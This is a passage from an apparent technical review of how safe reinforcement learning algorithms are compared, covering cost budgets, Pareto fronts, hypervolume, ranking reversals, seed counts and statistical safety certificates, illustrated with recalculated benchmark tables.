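Automatically adjusting the weight replaces one sensitive setting with two, the weight's starting value and its learning rate. The documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that high values of either can lead to low reward and low values can lead to violations. Tomilin and colleagues found cost less sensitive than this warning suggests. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed between 24.9 and 25.2 at learning rates of 3, 10 and 30, but its return varied between 23.7 and 39.4.

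The clipping limit on each update, an ordinary PPO setting, mattered far more. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25.3 to 81.2 at nearly the same cost. These sweeps used only three seeds per setting, but the difference is large. A return-cost curve traced with the original limit would have shown the performance of a badly tuned PPO-Lagrangian.

Some methods trace a curve without retraining. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the weight that a single trained model uses when it chooses actions, and measures the results at each value. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) does the same for a system that offers incentives to app users, and spending and revenue both fell smoothly as the weight rose. This takes much less compute than 2,000 training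 runs. But the curve describes only one model, and at weights far from those used in its training, it may do worse than a model trained for those weights.

### Hypervolume

Researchers who want one number for a whole front can use its hypervolume. With two measures, this is an area. They choose a reference point with a poor return and a high cost, and measure the area of all the combinations that are better than the reference point but no better than some policy on the front. For a single policy with return R and cost C, and a reference point with return R₀ and cost C₀, the area is a rectangle:

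hypervolume = (R − R₀) × (C₀ − C)

A policy that is worse than the reference point on either measure scores 0. With a reference return of 0 and a reference mean cost of 50, B scores 14 × 35 = 490 and C scores 16 × 24 = 384. Their rectangles overlap, so the front of B and C together scores 490 + 2 × 24 = 538. Adding A does not change this score, because A's rectangle lies inside B's.

The reference point can decide which policy looks better:

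| Reference return | Reference cost | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 140 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 490 | 384 |
| 0 | 200 | 2,590 | 2,784 |
| 10 | 50 | 140 | 144 |

With a reference return of 0, B has the larger hypervolume until the reference cost reaches 103, and C has the larger one beyond that. A high reference cost makes the difference between costs of 15 and 26 relatively small, so return decides the order. Setting the reference cost at 25 reintroduces the budget, since C then scores zero. Hypervolume therefore requires choosing a reference cost, which is much like choosing a threshold but harder to justify, because a reference cost of 200 doesn't correspond to any safety requirement.

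Hypervolume also favors algorithms that researchers tested at more weights, because adding a policy to a set can enlarge the area but never shrink it. An algorithm tested at 25 weights therefore has an advantage over one tested at three.

### SafeOR-Gym's two-stage rule

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, combined a front with a weighted score. Their benchmark consists of industrial planning problems such as running power plants, managing stock and scheduling maintenance. They tested eight algorithms on each problem over ten episodes. First they discarded every algorithm that another one dominated. Then they rescaled return and cost to run from 0 to 1 within each problem and scored the remaining algorithms by:

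S(α) = α × scaled return − (1 − α) × scaled cost

Here α is the importance of return relative to safety. The score was computed for 101 values of α from 0 to 1, and the algorithm that scored highest for the largest number of them was named best. This avoids choosing a single α, but it treats all values as equally reasonable, including α = 1, which ignores cost.

The rule was applied to a problem where the agent runs three compressors at a gas supply plant. Four of the eight algorithms were on the front, and two of them, SAC-Lagrangian and a version of it with a PID-controlled weight, had identical results. The last three columns come from applying the formula to the published averages, scaled over all eight algorithms.

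| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Scaled return | Scaled cost | Highest score for α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0 to 0.35 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, both versions | −274 | 11,461 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 to 1 |

Of the eight algorithms, only TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost budget of 25, but the two SAC versions ranked best under the rule, with a cost more than 450 times the budget. Return on this problem is the negative of what the agent spends on producing and buying gas. An agent can therefore raise its return by supplying less than customers ordered, and the shortfall appears only in the cost.

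Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favor algorithms with a high return. Rescaling also lets dominated algorithms affect the result. If B and C are the only policies, B has a scaled return and cost of 0 and C has 1 for both, so each wins for half the values of α, however far apart their costs are. If the scaling includes A, which can never win, A's return of 10 becomes the new zero, B's scaled return rises to 0.67, and B wins for three quarters of the values.

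The comparison can be nearly tied even when the policies are very different. On a raw-material blending problem, FOCOPS had a return of 0.01 and a cost of 180, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 524 and a cost of 33,597. By the same calculation, FOCOPS wins for 51 values of α and SAC-Lagrangian for 50.

Over the eight problems in the main comparison, the counts for five of the algorithms were:

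| Algorithm | Within budget | On the front | Named best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC with a PID-controlled weight | 1 | 3 | 1 |

TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first on every count. CPO met the budget twice as often as SAC-Lagrangian but was never named best, because this rule gives no credit for coming close to the best. For example, on the stock problem, all eight algorithms had zero cost and CPO's return was within 4% of the highest, but only CRPO was on the Pareto front.

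### Should a front replace the budget?

The main argument for a front is that it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. With a budget of 25 on Point Circle, CRPO passes with a cost of 24.7 and PPO-Lagrangian fails with 25.3, though few users would care about a difference of 0.6. A front also remains informative when every algorithm fails. On three of the SafeOR-Gym problems, no algorithm had a cost below 71, so a rule that ranks only feasible policies by return could not have ranked any of them.

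The main argument against is that a front gives credit to policies that nobody would want. In CRAX's Spider Lift task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two of its feet off the ground. Five of the eight algorithms are on the front for the easiest level:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| CRPO | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| P3O | 16.6 | 12.1 |
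| PPO | 16.8 | 59.5 |

FOCOPS is on the front because it has the lowest cost, although its return is close to zero. PPO is also on it because its return is 0.2 higher than P3O's, even though its cost is almost five times as high. The algorithm with the highest return is always on the front, however high its cost, unless another ties with it. A budget of 25 would at least exclude PPO. A front also lacks the saturation point that Ray and colleagues cited in favor of constraints.

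A front also involves hidden choices. It depends on how researchers measure cost, as the three example policies show, and someone eventually has to pick a policy from it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with several limits on harmfulness. Looser limits made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the paper chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance. Choosing a limit this way is reasonable for a product, but the limit then reflects what the method could achieve rather than how much harm is acceptable.

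Curves are better for comparing algorithms, and budgets are better for deciding whether to use a policy, because only a budget defines in advance what would be unacceptable. As a compromise for benchmarks, Spoor and colleagues suggest testing at two or three limits per task, on both steep and flat parts of the curve. For example, they recommend 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 5 and 400 for most of the running tasks. These limits are based on the shape of the curves, though, and a cost limit of 400 lets a robot break the speed limit for 40% of an episode.

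## When does the threshold or the metric change which algorithm wins?

Raising the budget d by five unsafe steps changes which of the three example policies wins. At d = 25, only A and B are feasible, and B wins because its return of 14 is higher than A's 10. At d = 30, C is also feasible and wins with a return of 16. The same change reduces C's share of episodes over budget from 100% to 0%.

### Why the ranking jumps

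The usual rule puts feasibility before return, so a policy's rank can change abruptly when its cost crosses the budget, while a much larger change in cost that doesn't cross the budget makes no difference. In the example, no policy is feasible when the budget is below 15. B wins from 15 up to 26, C wins at 26 and above, and A never wins.

When the score is the return minus a weighted cost, the winner can also change with the weight. Here, C wins if the weight is below about 0.18 and B wins if it is above. B and C score equally at the changeover, so a slightly wrong weight does little harm. With a budget there is no such tie. C is over the limit at a budget of 25.9, but at 26 it wins by two units of return.

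A sharp cutoff is right if the budget marks a real limit, just as a bridge rated for 25 tonnes should not carry 26. But that requires a reason for the specific number, and most benchmarks set the budget by convention.

### The convention of 25

The budget of 25 comes from the 2019 experiments by Ray and colleagues. Safety Gym itself lets the designer of each system choose the budget.

Seven years later, 25 is still the usual threshold. Tomilin and colleagues use it for every task in CRAX and for a check against Safety-Gymnasium, in which they trained the same four-legged robot in both simulators. Tetteh and Fleming, Belouadah and colleagues, and the 2026 study of ADRC-Lagrangian use it as well. SafeOR-Gym also applies it to industrial planning, where a unit of cost does not represent a robot in a hazard.

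The same cost budget can be stricter on one task than on another. In CRAX, an episode lasts 200 steps in Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to touch a target, and 2,000 steps in Point Push. If each unsafe step costs 1, a budget of 25 allows one unsafe step in 8 in Reacher Reach and one in 80 in Point Push.

### Who wins in CRAX?

Tomilin and colleagues summarise their results with each algorithm's safety percentage and number of wins. A win means the highest return among the algorithms whose cost was below 25. Eight tasks with three difficulty levels each give 24 cases. The last two columns below show normalised violation and normalised return, calculated from the same published averages with the 2019 formulas.

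| Algorithm | Wins | Safe cases | 2019 violation | 2019 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| PPO | 2 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 79% | 0.002 | 0.45 |

P3O won most often but went over budget in seven cases. PPO-Lagrangian went over budget in only one, with a cost of 25.3, but won only twice. A reader who cares most about return within the budget would choose P3O, and one who cares most about staying within the budget would choose PPO-Lagrangian.

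The safety percentage makes P3O look worse than it was. Its seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, so its violation by the 2019 formula is 0.012. Ray and colleagues accepted violations of 0.018 and 0.026 as close enough to zero. By their standard, P3O would count as safe and would have the highest return of the safe algorithms. It might still not dominate the others under their full protocol, because that also compares harm during training, and P3O did badly there.

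FOCOPS stayed within budget far more often than CRPO, but CRPO's violation score is about a seventh as large, so which one ranks higher depends on the safety metric. Nearly all of FOCOPS's score comes from the easiest level of Point Circle, where its cost was 32.5 and PPO's was 45, so the formula divides by a small number. CRPO had a larger overrun on the hardest level of Humanoid Velocity, where its cost was 36.3, but PPO's cost there was 606.5, so the formula divides by a much larger number and the overrun adds little to CRPO's score.

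### What if the limit were 20 or 30?

Several wins depended on small differences in cost, because a safe cost has to be strictly below 25. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. On the hardest level of Reacher Reach, CRPO had a return of 140.0 at a cost of 25.0 and lost to FOCOPS, which had a return of 125.4 at a cost of 24.2.

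The next table counts the wins for all eight algorithms again at different cost limits. It uses the same policies, which Tomilin and colleagues trained with a budget of 25, and changes only the scoring.

| Algorithm | Cost below 20 | Below 25 | Below 30 | Below 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| CRPO | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
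| PPOCost | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No safe algorithm | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 31, CRPO has the most wins, and P3O is safe in all 24 cases instead of 17. With a limit of 30, P3O still leads by one win. The leader changes because of a single case, the middle level of Humanoid Velocity, where CRPO's cost was 30.0. PPO-Lagrangian loses both its wins when the limit rises, because its returns in those cases beat only the rivals whose costs were within 25.

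This recount tests only the scoring rule. FOCOPS has no wins at 20 largely because it was trained with a cost limit of 25 and used most of it. With a training limit of 20, it would probably have cut its cost, but we can't tell from these results how much return it would have lost. Still, the recount shows that a win count at one limit is weak evidence about which algorithm would win at another, even a close one.

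### Budgets that do not bind

PPO, which ignores cost, won in two settings. On the easiest level of Humanoid Height it had a return of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2, and on the middle level of Walker Pathway it had a return of 10,434 at a cost of 21.8. In both cases the cost limit was non-binding, meaning that the agent could pursue reward without regard to safety and still finish within budget.

An ideal constrained algorithm would ignore cost in these cases and match PPO. The comparison therefore measures how well each algorithm maximises return and how much return it gives up needlessly, not whether it can keep cost within a limit. On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793, about half of PPO's return, at a cost of 6.4. Its weight on cost should have stayed at zero, because its average cost never exceeded the budget during training. The published curve averages ten seeds, so single runs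 may have exceeded the budget, but Tomilin and colleagues do not explain the lower return.

Running an unconstrained algorithm can show whether a budget binds, but the result depends on the algorithm, because one may find riskier ways to earn reward than another. On the easiest level of Humanoid Height, PPO stayed within budget, while SAC, which also ignores cost, went over. SAC-Lagrangian earned 4,988 in reward within the budget, far more than PPO-Lagrangian.

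A task can also be so hard to do safely that winning means nothing. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, the six-legged robot has to walk with four feet off the ground. Among the algorithms that stayed within budget, P3O had a return of 0.1 and the rest had 0.0. This counts as one of P3O's eight wins, although the robot hardly moved. PPO had a return of 15.6 but broke the constraint.

### Should every task have the same budget?

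Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue against using the same budget for every task, because a loose budget makes easy tasks trivial and a tight one makes hard tasks impossible. They instead set budgets from 5 for running robots to 40 for a robot that presses buttons. They also repeated their experiments with a budget of 20 on every task, and report that returns on the pushing and button tasks fell to near zero for all methods, which made the methods indistinguishable.

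The paper's own method, PbCRL, learns which behaviour is unsafe from comparisons between pairs of recorded runs. A program, rather than a human judge, labels the runs using the true costs. PPO-BT and RLSF also learn the constraint from such labels, while PPO-Lagrangian receives the true cost and serves as a reference. Each cell gives the return, with the cost in brackets.

| Task and budget | PPO-Lagrangian | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
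|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 3.20 (34.9) | 4.09 (41.9) | 1.07 (20.1) |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 (19.8) | 1.77 (20.7) | 1.90 (28.2) | 0.73 (14.4) |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 8.73 (37.5) | 9.01 (50.8) | −2.01 (4.3) |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 (18.5) | 1.78 (19.1) | 1.97 (25.7) | −2.73 (3.4) |

These results only partly support the claim, because the tight budget compressed the returns without making the methods equivalent. On Push, three methods had nearly the same return, but RLSF's was less than half as high. On Button, the relative gap between PPO-Lagrangian and PbCRL grew from 3% to 47% under the tighter budget. The methods also still differed in cost, with PPO-BT well over budget on both tasks.

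The same experiment contains a stronger example of threshold sensitivity, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. The budget changed on five of their six tasks. If the usual rule ranks the three methods that learn the constraint, the winner changes on three of those five:

| Task | Winner at the original budget | Winner at 20 | Earlier winner's cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PbCRL (budget 5) | RLSF | 20.25 |
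| Walker2d | PPO-BT (budget 5) | PbCRL | 20.43 |
| Push | PbCRL (budget 35) | RLSF | 20.66 |

In every case the earlier winner still had the higher return and lost because it was over budget by less than 1. Unlike in the CRAX recount, these agents were trained for the budget used in the comparison, so retraining does not remove the problem. An algorithm that drives cost toward the budget is about as likely to end up slightly above it as slightly below.

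Budgets that suit each task make a benchmark more informative, but researchers who set them after seeing results could unintentionally favour a particular method. Fixing several budgets in advance reduces both this risk and the risk of relying on an uninformative budget.

### Three budgets and one average

Offline research already tests each method at several budgets. Most papers follow the protocol from the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which uses three budgets per task. Bai and colleagues list them as 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Methods that accept the budget as an input are trained once and tested at all three budgets, while methods that build the budget into training, such as CPQ, need a separate policy for each.

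Testing at three budgets makes it harder to win by a lucky choice of threshold. Much of that benefit disappears in the next step, when researchers average the three normalised costs and call the method safe if the average is below 1. Suppose a policy costs 30 whatever the budget:

| Budget | Cost / budget | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50 | No |
| 40 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 80 | 0.375 | Yes |
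| Average | 0.875 | Counts as safe |

The policy exceeds the tightest budget by half and still passes. For any policy with a constant cost C, the average ratio of cost to budget is C × (1/20 + 1/40 + 1/80) / 3, or about C / 34.3. The three budgets are then equivalent to a single budget of about 34.3, so such a policy can exceed the tightest budget by up to 71% and still pass. A policy that adapts to the budget could exceed the tightest one by even more and still pass, with a cost just under 60 at the budget of 20 and no cost at the other two.

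Bai and colleagues and Su and colleagues both average in this way, and the flaw affects entries in their tables. Plain imitation of all the recorded data ignores the budget, so its cost should be about the same in all three tests. Its average on PointGoal1 is 0.95, which implies a cost of about 33. By the same calculation, imitation broke the budget of 20 on four of the six Safety-Gymnasium tasks where Bai and colleagues count it as safe. Su and colleagues say their method satisfies the constraint on 35 of 38 tasks, but their table also reports averages, so it doesn't show on how many tasks the method met all three budgets.

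One simple remedy is to require a method to pass at every budget. Researchers could also average only the amount by which its cost exceeds each budget. The policy with a cost of 30 exceeds the budget of 20 by 50% and stays within the other two, so its average excess is 17%, which is correctly above zero. Both remedies keep the advantage of testing at several budgets.

Averaging again, this time over tasks, can reverse a comparison. The comparison below uses Bai and colleagues' results on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks for FISOR, the 2024 diffusion method, and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs.

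| Method | Tasks with a score below 1 | Average score over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 11 | 3.81 |
| CDT | 9 | 1.09 |

FISOR passes more tasks than CDT, but its failures are severe, with scores of up to 18.02, compared with a worst score of 3.45 for CDT. A user who can test a method on one task before relying on it might prefer FISOR, while one who has to choose without testing would have good reason to prefer CDT.

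### Four causes of a reversal

Reversals in this literature have four main causes, and a reader needs different information to detect each of them.

| Cause | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | In 2019, CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but ranked below both for being over budget | Return and cost for each task |
| Aggregation | FISOR passes more tasks than CDT, but CDT has the lower average cost | Results for each task at each budget |
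| Timing | SAC-Lagrangian had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian but shorter violations, so EMCC favoured it | Costs throughout training, in order |
| Tail | SAC-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than SAC but a far costlier worst tenth of episodes | The cost of every test episode |

Readers can check a paper for threshold and aggregation effects if it publishes full results for each task, as the recount of CRAX illustrates, but those results don't show timing or tail effects.

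Several causes can also combine to change which algorithm wins. In a tuning experiment on the easiest level of Point Goal, Tomilin and colleagues stopped training after 300 million steps. FOCOPS had a return of 36.8 at a cost of 24.8, and that result would have won. In the main experiment, after 500 million steps, its return was slightly higher but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won. The tuning experiment used three seeds and the main one used ten, so the 0.3 difference in cost may come from the seeds rather than the extra training.

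## How large must a difference be to mean anything?

A cost difference of 0.2 decided whether FOCOPS or PPO-Lagrangian won the easiest level of Point Goal, and that difference could easily be noise. To tell, a reader has to know how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from training. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random events it learns from, so two runs of one algorithm can produce quite different behaviour. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated legged robots with ten seeds per method and counted falls. On HalfCheetah, one comparison method averaged 1,298 falls in one batch of ten runs and 2,852 in another batch with the same settings. The standard deviation was well above the average in both batches, which suggests that a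 few runs accounted for much of the total.

Test episodes add an error that takes less computation to reduce. If a policy's episodic cost has a standard deviation of 30, its average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 30/√128, or about 2.7. Running more episodes shrinks this error but doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained robots from recorded data on fifteen tasks with five seeds each. They later retested the networks on 2,000 episodes instead of 100, and none of the fifteen safe-or-unsafe verdicts changed. On one task, though, the cost ranged from 4.7 to 59.1 between seeds.

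The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one moment in training, matters when cost swings. When Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated around 25 in both, so a run could pass or fail a cost limit of 25 depending on when it stopped. Daneshmand and colleagues average the return over the last 10% of training, which smooths out such swings but describes a series of policies instead of the one a user would deploy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test cost is worse, because part of that low cost is luck, and measuring how much requires fresh episodes.

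Researchers also have to report whether the agent chose its actions at random during evaluation, as it does in training. Tomilin and colleagues describe their figures in one place as averages over test episodes of the final policy, and in another as sums from training episodes, where the agent draws its actions at random. For a policy with a cost of 24.9, the difference could change whether it meets the cost limit.

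### How many seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of CRAX's eight tasks. They measured how the 95% confidence interval around the average final score narrows as seeds are added. The table gives the interval's half-width as a share of the average, and the equivalent half-width for an average cost of 25.

| Seeds | Half-width | Interval around a cost of 25 |
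|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 2.5 to 47.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 15 to 35 |
| 5 | 22% | 19.5 to 30.5 |

These percentages average over algorithms and over both return and cost, so they don't give the interval for any one algorithm's cost. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. Even with 20 seeds, intervals on the hardest tasks were about 30%, because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

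On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the spread grew when the other 17 were added. This can easily happen by chance. If one run in five goes badly wrong, three runs will all avoid the problem 51% of the time, and the resulting interval will give no sign of it. The 2019 Safety Gym experiments used three seeds, as did most of the 2026 results on the worst tenth of episodes.

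*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about ten runs. It compares several kinds of 95% interval for DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, on a small navigation problem. Four of the intervals missed the average the paper had estimated from 250 runs. In this example, the bootstrap, a common method, needed about 20 runs to produce accurate intervals, and an accurate estimate of average performance needed about 30.

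### Why is safety harder to establish than return?

When an algorithm steers its cost towards the budget, a small error can change whether it counts as safe. In a tuning experiment on Point Goal, Tomilin and colleagues trained P3O with eleven combinations of settings and three seeds for each. The cost was always between 24.0 and 25.5, close to the budget of 25. Five combinations were below the budget, five were above it, and one was at 25.0 after rounding. Return ranged from 26.2 to 37.4. The settings probably made a real difference to return, but which combinations met the budget may have been due to chance.

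More testing helps surprisingly little with such close calls. Suppose episodic cost has a standard deviation of 20, and a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that a policy's expected cost is below 25. The number of episodes needed is roughly:

n = (1.645 × 20 / gap)²

The gap is the distance between the average cost and the budget. With an average of 20, about 44 episodes are enough. With an average of 24.9, it takes about 108,000. If the expected cost is exactly 25, no number of episodes will reliably show whether the policy meets the budget. A designer can avoid this by training to a budget somewhat below the one in the test, though this gives up some return.

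### Three rules for calling a method safe

Suppose a method's three training runs, each with a different seed, produce policies with costs of 5, 10 and 50, and the budget is 25. Most papers average over seeds before comparing the cost with the budget. The average is 21.7, so the method passes, even though one of its three policies has a cost of twice the budget.

A stricter rule requires every seed to be within budget, and this method fails it. Another possibility is to require the upper confidence limit on the average to be within budget. The textbook formula for that limit is:

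upper limit = average + t × s / √n

Here n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is a multiplier that depends on n. For three seeds and 95% confidence, t is 2.92, so the limit is 21.7 + 2.92 × 24.7 / √3, or about 63. The method fails this rule as well. Other invented results separate the rules:

| Cost of each seed | Average | Every seed within 25? | Upper limit |
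|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 50 | 21.7 | No | 63.2 |
| 5, 10, 24 | 13.0 | Yes | 29.6 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 20.0 | Yes | 23.4 |
| 10 for 19 seeds, 50 for one | 12.0 | No | 15.5 |

Under the every-seed rule, researchers can improve a method's odds of passing by running fewer seeds. If one training run in ten goes over budget, a method has a 73% chance of passing with three seeds but only a 12% chance with 20. The upper limit instead penalises small samples. In the second row, it fails a method whose three policies were all within budget. But because it is a limit on the average, it passes the method in the last row despite the one bad run. The formula also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, which a cluster of good runs plus one very bad run does not.

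Haroon and Fleming report a real case close to the first row. On PointCircle1, their method had an average cost of 21.0 over five seeds with a budget of 25, so it counts as safe. Two of the five networks exceeded the budget, with costs of 59.1 and 27.6, and the other three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3. By the formula above, the upper limit for the average is about 43. They also checked whether statistics of a network's training data could predict a bad network, but each statistic explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost, so they had to run the networks to find the bad ones.

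Someone about to deploy a single network should test that network, since the other seeds hardly matter in that case. When comparing algorithms, it is useful to report the share of seeds over budget alongside the average, because it shows how often training will produce a policy that the next user has to throw away.

### Should a safety score ignore extreme runs?

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended two tools for results that rest on few runs. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results. A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might vary. To compute it, a program draws runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a set of the same size. It computes the score, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of scores. When several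 tasks contribute to one score, the program redraws the runs separately for each task.

To check bootstrap intervals, Agarwal and colleagues made 200 runs, drew 10,000 small sets from them, and counted how often the interval from a small set contained the value from all 200. Sets of ten runs gave good intervals, but sets of three gave intervals that were too narrow. One reason is that a redrawn set can't contain a run worse than the worst one observed. For three runs with costs of 5, 10 and 50, a bootstrap interval for the average can't extend above 50.

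Trimming is reasonable for return, where one failed run shouldn't decide which algorithm is typically better, but it is a poor choice for cost. If six seeds have a cost of 5 and two have a cost of 100, the mean is 28.75 but the interquartile mean is 5, the same as if all eight seeds had a cost of 5. Girstl and colleagues trimmed cost as well as return in their room-navigation results, so their figures describe a typical run and could hide two of the ten seeds being far over budget. Daneshmand and colleagues trim in their plots but give plain means and standard deviations in their main table, so readers can at least see when a few runs were much worse than the rest.

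### Runs that never reach the goal

The number of falls in a fixed amount of training is a misleading score if some agents never learn the task. Daneshmand and colleagues instead count the falls before an agent becomes competent. Their method, SafeExplorer, switches to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a region the designer considers safe. They set a return threshold for each robot and count falls until the smoothed return reaches it and stays there for a whole smoothing window, usually about 5% of training. PPO met this criterion on five of ten seeds for a four-legged robot called Go1, but would have met it on all ten if a single crossing had been enough.

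Some runs never reach the bar. Daneshmand and colleagues treat these runs as unfinished, so the falls so far are only a lower bound on the number needed to reach it. Treating those falls as the final count would give the best possible score to an agent that stood still and never fell, while dropping the runs could make a method look safe because of one lucky seed. Beside each average, they report how many seeds reached the bar. For Go1, SafeExplorer reached it on all ten seeds after about 154 falls. For the Ant robot, it did so after about 24, and none of the five comparison methods reached it on any seed.

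On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer reached the bar of 4,800 on three of ten seeds, while a comparison method that penalises unsafe states reached it on five. With ten seeds each, this difference could easily be due to chance. The bar came from the standard version of the task, where episodes never end early, but Daneshmand and colleagues had added a rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. This made 4,800 harder to reach, and no method in their main comparison averaged that much. They refused to lower the bar, arguing that changing it after seeing a poor result defeats the purpose of fixing it in advance.

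Instead, they reported results at seven bars per robot, which revealed a reversal that the single bar would have hidden. At the lowest HalfCheetah bar, 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on all ten seeds after about one fall, compared with nine seeds and eight falls for SafeExplorer. From 2,850 upwards, no method both reached the bar on more seeds and had fewer falls than SafeExplorer.

A narrow statistical interval can also distract from a larger uncertainty about which falls to count. Over the whole of training on HalfCheetah, PPO fell 255 times as often as SafeExplorer, with a 95% interval of 148 to 491. But this leaves out 168 falls that occurred while the recovery controller was learning. Adding these to SafeExplorer's 15 reduces the ratio to 21, far below the interval. The same addition reduces the ratio for Ant from 43 to 2.

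### What a cost certificate guarantees

Besides averages, Haroon and Fleming calculate upper limits for their trained policies, each with 90% confidence. The limits are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever the shape of the cost distribution, but they require independent test episodes.

One upper limit on the probability that an episode exceeds the budget comes from applying the Clopper–Pearson method to 100 episodes from each of five seeds. On PointGoal2, the average cost was 20.8, below the budget of 25, but the upper limit on this probability was 31.8%. Because the limit pools the seeds, it applies to a network picked at random from the five. The limit for a particular network would be looser.

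The other limit applies to expected cost. If M is the highest possible cost of an episode, V is the variance of the observed costs and δ is the permitted chance of error, the standard formula is:

E[C] ≤ average + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The last term allows for rare, very costly episodes that the test may have missed. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it is about 71 for 100 episodes, so a test of that size could never certify a budget of 25, even if every episode had zero cost. With 2,000 episodes it falls to 3.5. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran 2,000 new episodes for every network. These are four of the fifteen tasks:

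| Task | Budget | Average cost over seeds | Upper limit, worst seed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2.3 | 12.2 | Yes |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 17.3 | 24.1 | Yes |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | No |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 21.0 | 65.8 | No |

Ten tasks passed on every seed, compared with twelve that count as safe by average cost. The stricter test probably rejected a safe method on CarButton2, where every network's measured cost was within budget, but it correctly rejected the one on PointCircle1, where two networks exceeded it.

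The 90% confidence applies to each network separately. With 75 networks, up to seven or eight limits could be wrong on average, though the formula is conservative and the number is probably lower. For all 75 limits to hold together with 90% confidence, δ would have to be 0.1/75. That raises the last term from 3.5 to 8.5, and at least four of the ten certified tasks would then fail certification.

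The paper's main certificate covers the training data. The method ranks recorded episodes by estimated safety and trains the policy to imitate the safest ones. It then uses 200 labelled episodes to test whether at most 25% of the selected recordings are over budget. The guarantee doesn't apply to the policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were over budget, but the policy's average cost was 58.9, against a budget of 20.

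The confidence level limits to 10% the probability that a selection both breaks the 25% limit and is certified, but it does not limit the share of certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the labelling 6,000 times for the Ant task, and the procedure issued only 25 certificates, all of them wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, since 25 in 6,000 is far below 10%. They therefore recommend estimating how often a task would receive a certificate, and distrusting certificates on tasks that rarely receive one.
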